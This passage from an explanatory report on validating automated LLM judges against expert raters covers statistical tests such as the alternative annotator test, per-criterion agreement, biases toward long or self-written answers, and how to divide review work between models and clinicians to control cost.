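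The rate of agreement alone is not enough to determine which row applies. Cases with independently known answers can help, because they reveal how often the experts are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to work out a judge's true accuracy from known human error rates, again assuming that the judge and the humans make independent mistakes.

When experts are often wrong, agreement with them can barely separate good judges from bad ones. If experts are right 60% of the time, a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 58% of cases, and a judge no better than they are agrees on 52%. A sample of 100 cases could easily miss that difference. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and cites a study in which models scored 67% on a measure of accuracy and humans scored 57%.

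As in the Japanese study, a judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other is not necessarily more expert. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to people in crisis, uses a panel of three models as its judge. The average kappa was 0.73 between the panel's majority verdict and individual clinicians, and 0.64 between the clinicians themselves. The paper does not treat this as evidence of superior expertise, and the developers had chosen the panel from 455 combinations for its agreement with these same clinicians.

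### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that does not require known answers. It compares the model with each member of a group of experts, using the rest of the group as the standard. At least three people must have judged a set of 50 to 100 items. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert. On each item, measure how well the model's verdict matches the remaining experts' verdicts, and do the same for the expert who was left out.
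2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as that expert ($\rho_f$), and the share on which the expert matches at least as well as the model ($\rho_h$). Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the expert's share, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Use a t-test to check whether $\rho_f$ is reliably above what remains of $\rho_h$. If it is, the model beats that expert.
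5. Repeat this for every expert, correcting for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three dietitians judge 100 replies, and one is left out to be compared with the model. The model matches the other two dietitians better on 15 replies, the left-out dietitian matches them better on 20, and the remaining 65 are ties. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.80 and the left-out dietitian's is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the model's share must be reliably above the dietitian's share minus 0.2, which is 0.65, and it is (p ≈ 0.007). With an allowance of 0.1, it must be reliably above 0.75, and 100 replies are too few to show that (p ≈ 0.2).

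The model can therefore beat a dietitian even if it matches the others slightly less well than the dietitian does. Calderon and colleagues make the largest allowance for experts because experts cost the most, but a missed overdose is just as harmful however much a physician's time costs. A hospital could choose a smaller allowance if it is willing to have more cases judged. In the data that Calderon and colleagues analysed, models that passed typically needed 100 to 150 items with an allowance of 0.1, and fewer than 100 with 0.2. They also suggest that high-stakes users require a model to beat more than half of the experts.

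The test rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when verdicts are categories, a model gets the best possible result by always giving the majority verdict. Like a majority vote, the test penalises anyone who notices what most of the panel missed. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a developer could make a model pass by comparing it with weak experts, so they ask researchers to report who the experts were and how well they agreed.

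In practice, the same people seldom judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that they do. It replaces one of three human verdicts on each item with the model's and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most a tenth of its original value. If Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

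Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of human judgements. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. On one set of images with known right answers, eight of the nine model-prompt pairings that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate pairings did. In simulations, a model giving random verdicts could pass when the humans' alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

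### One criterion at a time

An automated judge can pass overall and still do badly on an important part of the task. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on colour features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on each criterion separately. Community health workers in Rwanda submitted clinical questions, which five models and local clinicians answered. Six other clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, discussing any scores that differed by more than a point. Five models then scored the same answers. The study counted a judge as matching the six clinicians on a criterion if its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs, with 95% probability.

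| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Overall severity compared with clinicians | Change in the odds of a higher score for a longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Similar | × 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | × 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | × 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | × 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | × 1.98 |
| Clinicians | | | × 1.20 |

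(A longer answer here is one standard deviation longer. The paper's discussion gives GPT-5 only one matched criterion.)

Claude's overall severity was close to the clinicians' partly because it was too lenient on some criteria and too harsh on others, and these errors offset each other. Nearly all the judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, although the clinicians found bias in some of them. Combining the judges into a jury raised the number of matched criteria only to five, even though Williams and colleagues had chosen the jury's weights to fit these clinicians' scores. All five judges are now old models, and newer ones may do better.

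Matching the clinicians' average is also a weak requirement, because a judge could have the right average and still score individual answers wrongly. Weighted kappa averaged 0.22 between a model and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians.

Agreement varies between criteria in other studies too. In the ophthalmology study, kappa between the judge and the senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 for both accuracy and empathy but 0.44 for completeness. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) therefore use physicians' ratings to adjust a judge's instructions separately for each criterion, rather than assuming that good agreement on one criterion carries over to another.

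Experts can score the same 100 answers on every criterion, so testing the judge on each criterion need not take more answers. Rare faults are an exception. If 5% of answers contain demographic bias, a sample of 100 has only about five examples, and the developer will have to look for more.

### Borderline, altered and optimised work

Most replies in an ordinary sample are clearly acceptable or clearly poor, so a developer should add replies that experts find borderline. Reporting results separately for cases where experts were unanimous and cases where they were split also helps. Pakull and colleagues did this for judges scoring single texts, and found that the spread of the judges' verdicts differed most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. However, their measure is strictest on those cases, and the judges' average error there was slightly smaller. Even so, when a judge contradicts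 a unanimous panel, the disagreement can hardly be a legitimate difference of opinion.

Altering a case can show what a judge responds to. Some changes, such as reversing the order of two texts, should make no difference, but when Pakull and colleagues did this with discharge summaries, judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. Who wrote an answer should not matter either, but Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did.

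Other changes should lower the score, such as the wrong doses that Farrow and colleagues inserted into medical answers. A judge may overlook an error it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, and underrated more accurate ones. Developers should therefore check a judge on answers from every model it will mark, especially models stronger than the judge.

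A developer could test the judge on work optimised for its score by having a model write 100 answers to each question, keeping the one the judge scores highest, and asking experts to compare it with one picked at random, without telling them which is which. If the judge scores the selected answers much higher than the random ones but the experts see little improvement, the judge is probably rewarding a proxy for quality. Length is an obvious candidate, since several of the judges used by Williams and colleagues favoured long answers despite being told not to. The developer should repeat the comparison after training a model on the judge's scores.

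Pakull and colleagues also counted how many decisions would change if an automated judge replaced the experts. For each task, they used a judge that had agreed comparatively well with the experts. The judge put 57% of ratings in a different category and changed the winner in 42% of comparisons. Experts had preferred the human-written discharge summary 85% of the time, while the judge chose it 66% of the time. A hospital using the judge to decide whether software should write its summaries would have seen a much weaker case for keeping human authors.

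### Dividing the work

A judge that fails some of these tests can still do part of the job, such as applying criteria that experts have written. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians specified the key facts that a summary of a patient's care should contain, and ten models voted on whether each was present. The models' verdict had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a kappa of 0.85 between a judge and physicians, who both sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into the same four categories. Writing criteria is worth the experts' time if the criteria apply to thousands of cases, but not if every task needs its own rubric, as in MKA. The judge will also miss any fault that the criteria don't cover.

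Experts can instead record what they observe and let a formula combine their observations. This would have worked better for Einhorn's pathologists than their overall ratings did. It makes verdicts more consistent but saves little money, because an expert still examines every case. The formula also fails in "broken leg" cases, where a rare fact it leaves out changes the answer, so the organisation should let experts overrule it and check later whether they were right.

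The largest savings come from having models screen the work and experts decide the hard cases. Williams and colleagues paid clinicians $9.17 per answer, while the most expensive model judge cost about $0.12. At those rates, clinicians alone would cost $9,170 for 1,000 answers. If a model screened them all and referred a fifth to clinicians, the total would be about $1,950.

These savings depend on sending experts the cases that a model cannot judge, but models rarely flag those cases. Philipp and colleagues let both physicians and models abstain. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers overall, and the one that agreed best with physicians never abstained. The other two abstained more often, but the difficulty of the question made little difference. The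 models were mostly small and ran on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones might be better at flagging cases they cannot judge.

An organisation could instead refer cases to an expert when two automated judges disagree. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test that uses riddles from many cultures, found that human scorers also disagreed more often on those cases. But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors, which comparing their verdicts would not reveal.

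Screening can also let serious errors through. The judge that Pakull and colleagues chose for finding errors in letters to cancer patients missed 10% of the errors that experts considered major or critical (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). It also raised many false alarms. Experts who read only the flagged passages would never see the errors it missed, so they should also check a random sample of what the judge passes. If 2% of passed answers are unacceptable, a sample of 40 has a 45% chance of containing none, while a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. At the Rwandan rate, checking 150 answers would add about $1,380 and bring the total to $3,330, little more than a third of the cost of using clinicians alone.

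However an organisation divides the work, the guidelines and models it uses will change. It could keep a fixed set of about 100 cases and have both the experts and the judge score them again after each change. If the experts' verdicts have changed by more than their usual inconsistency, the standard has changed, and the rubric or the training examples need updating. If only the judge's verdicts have changed, the cause is probably the model or its prompt. Pakull and colleagues suggest storing every verdict with the model version, the prompt and the time, which would let a hospital find and rescore everything an outdated judge had marked.
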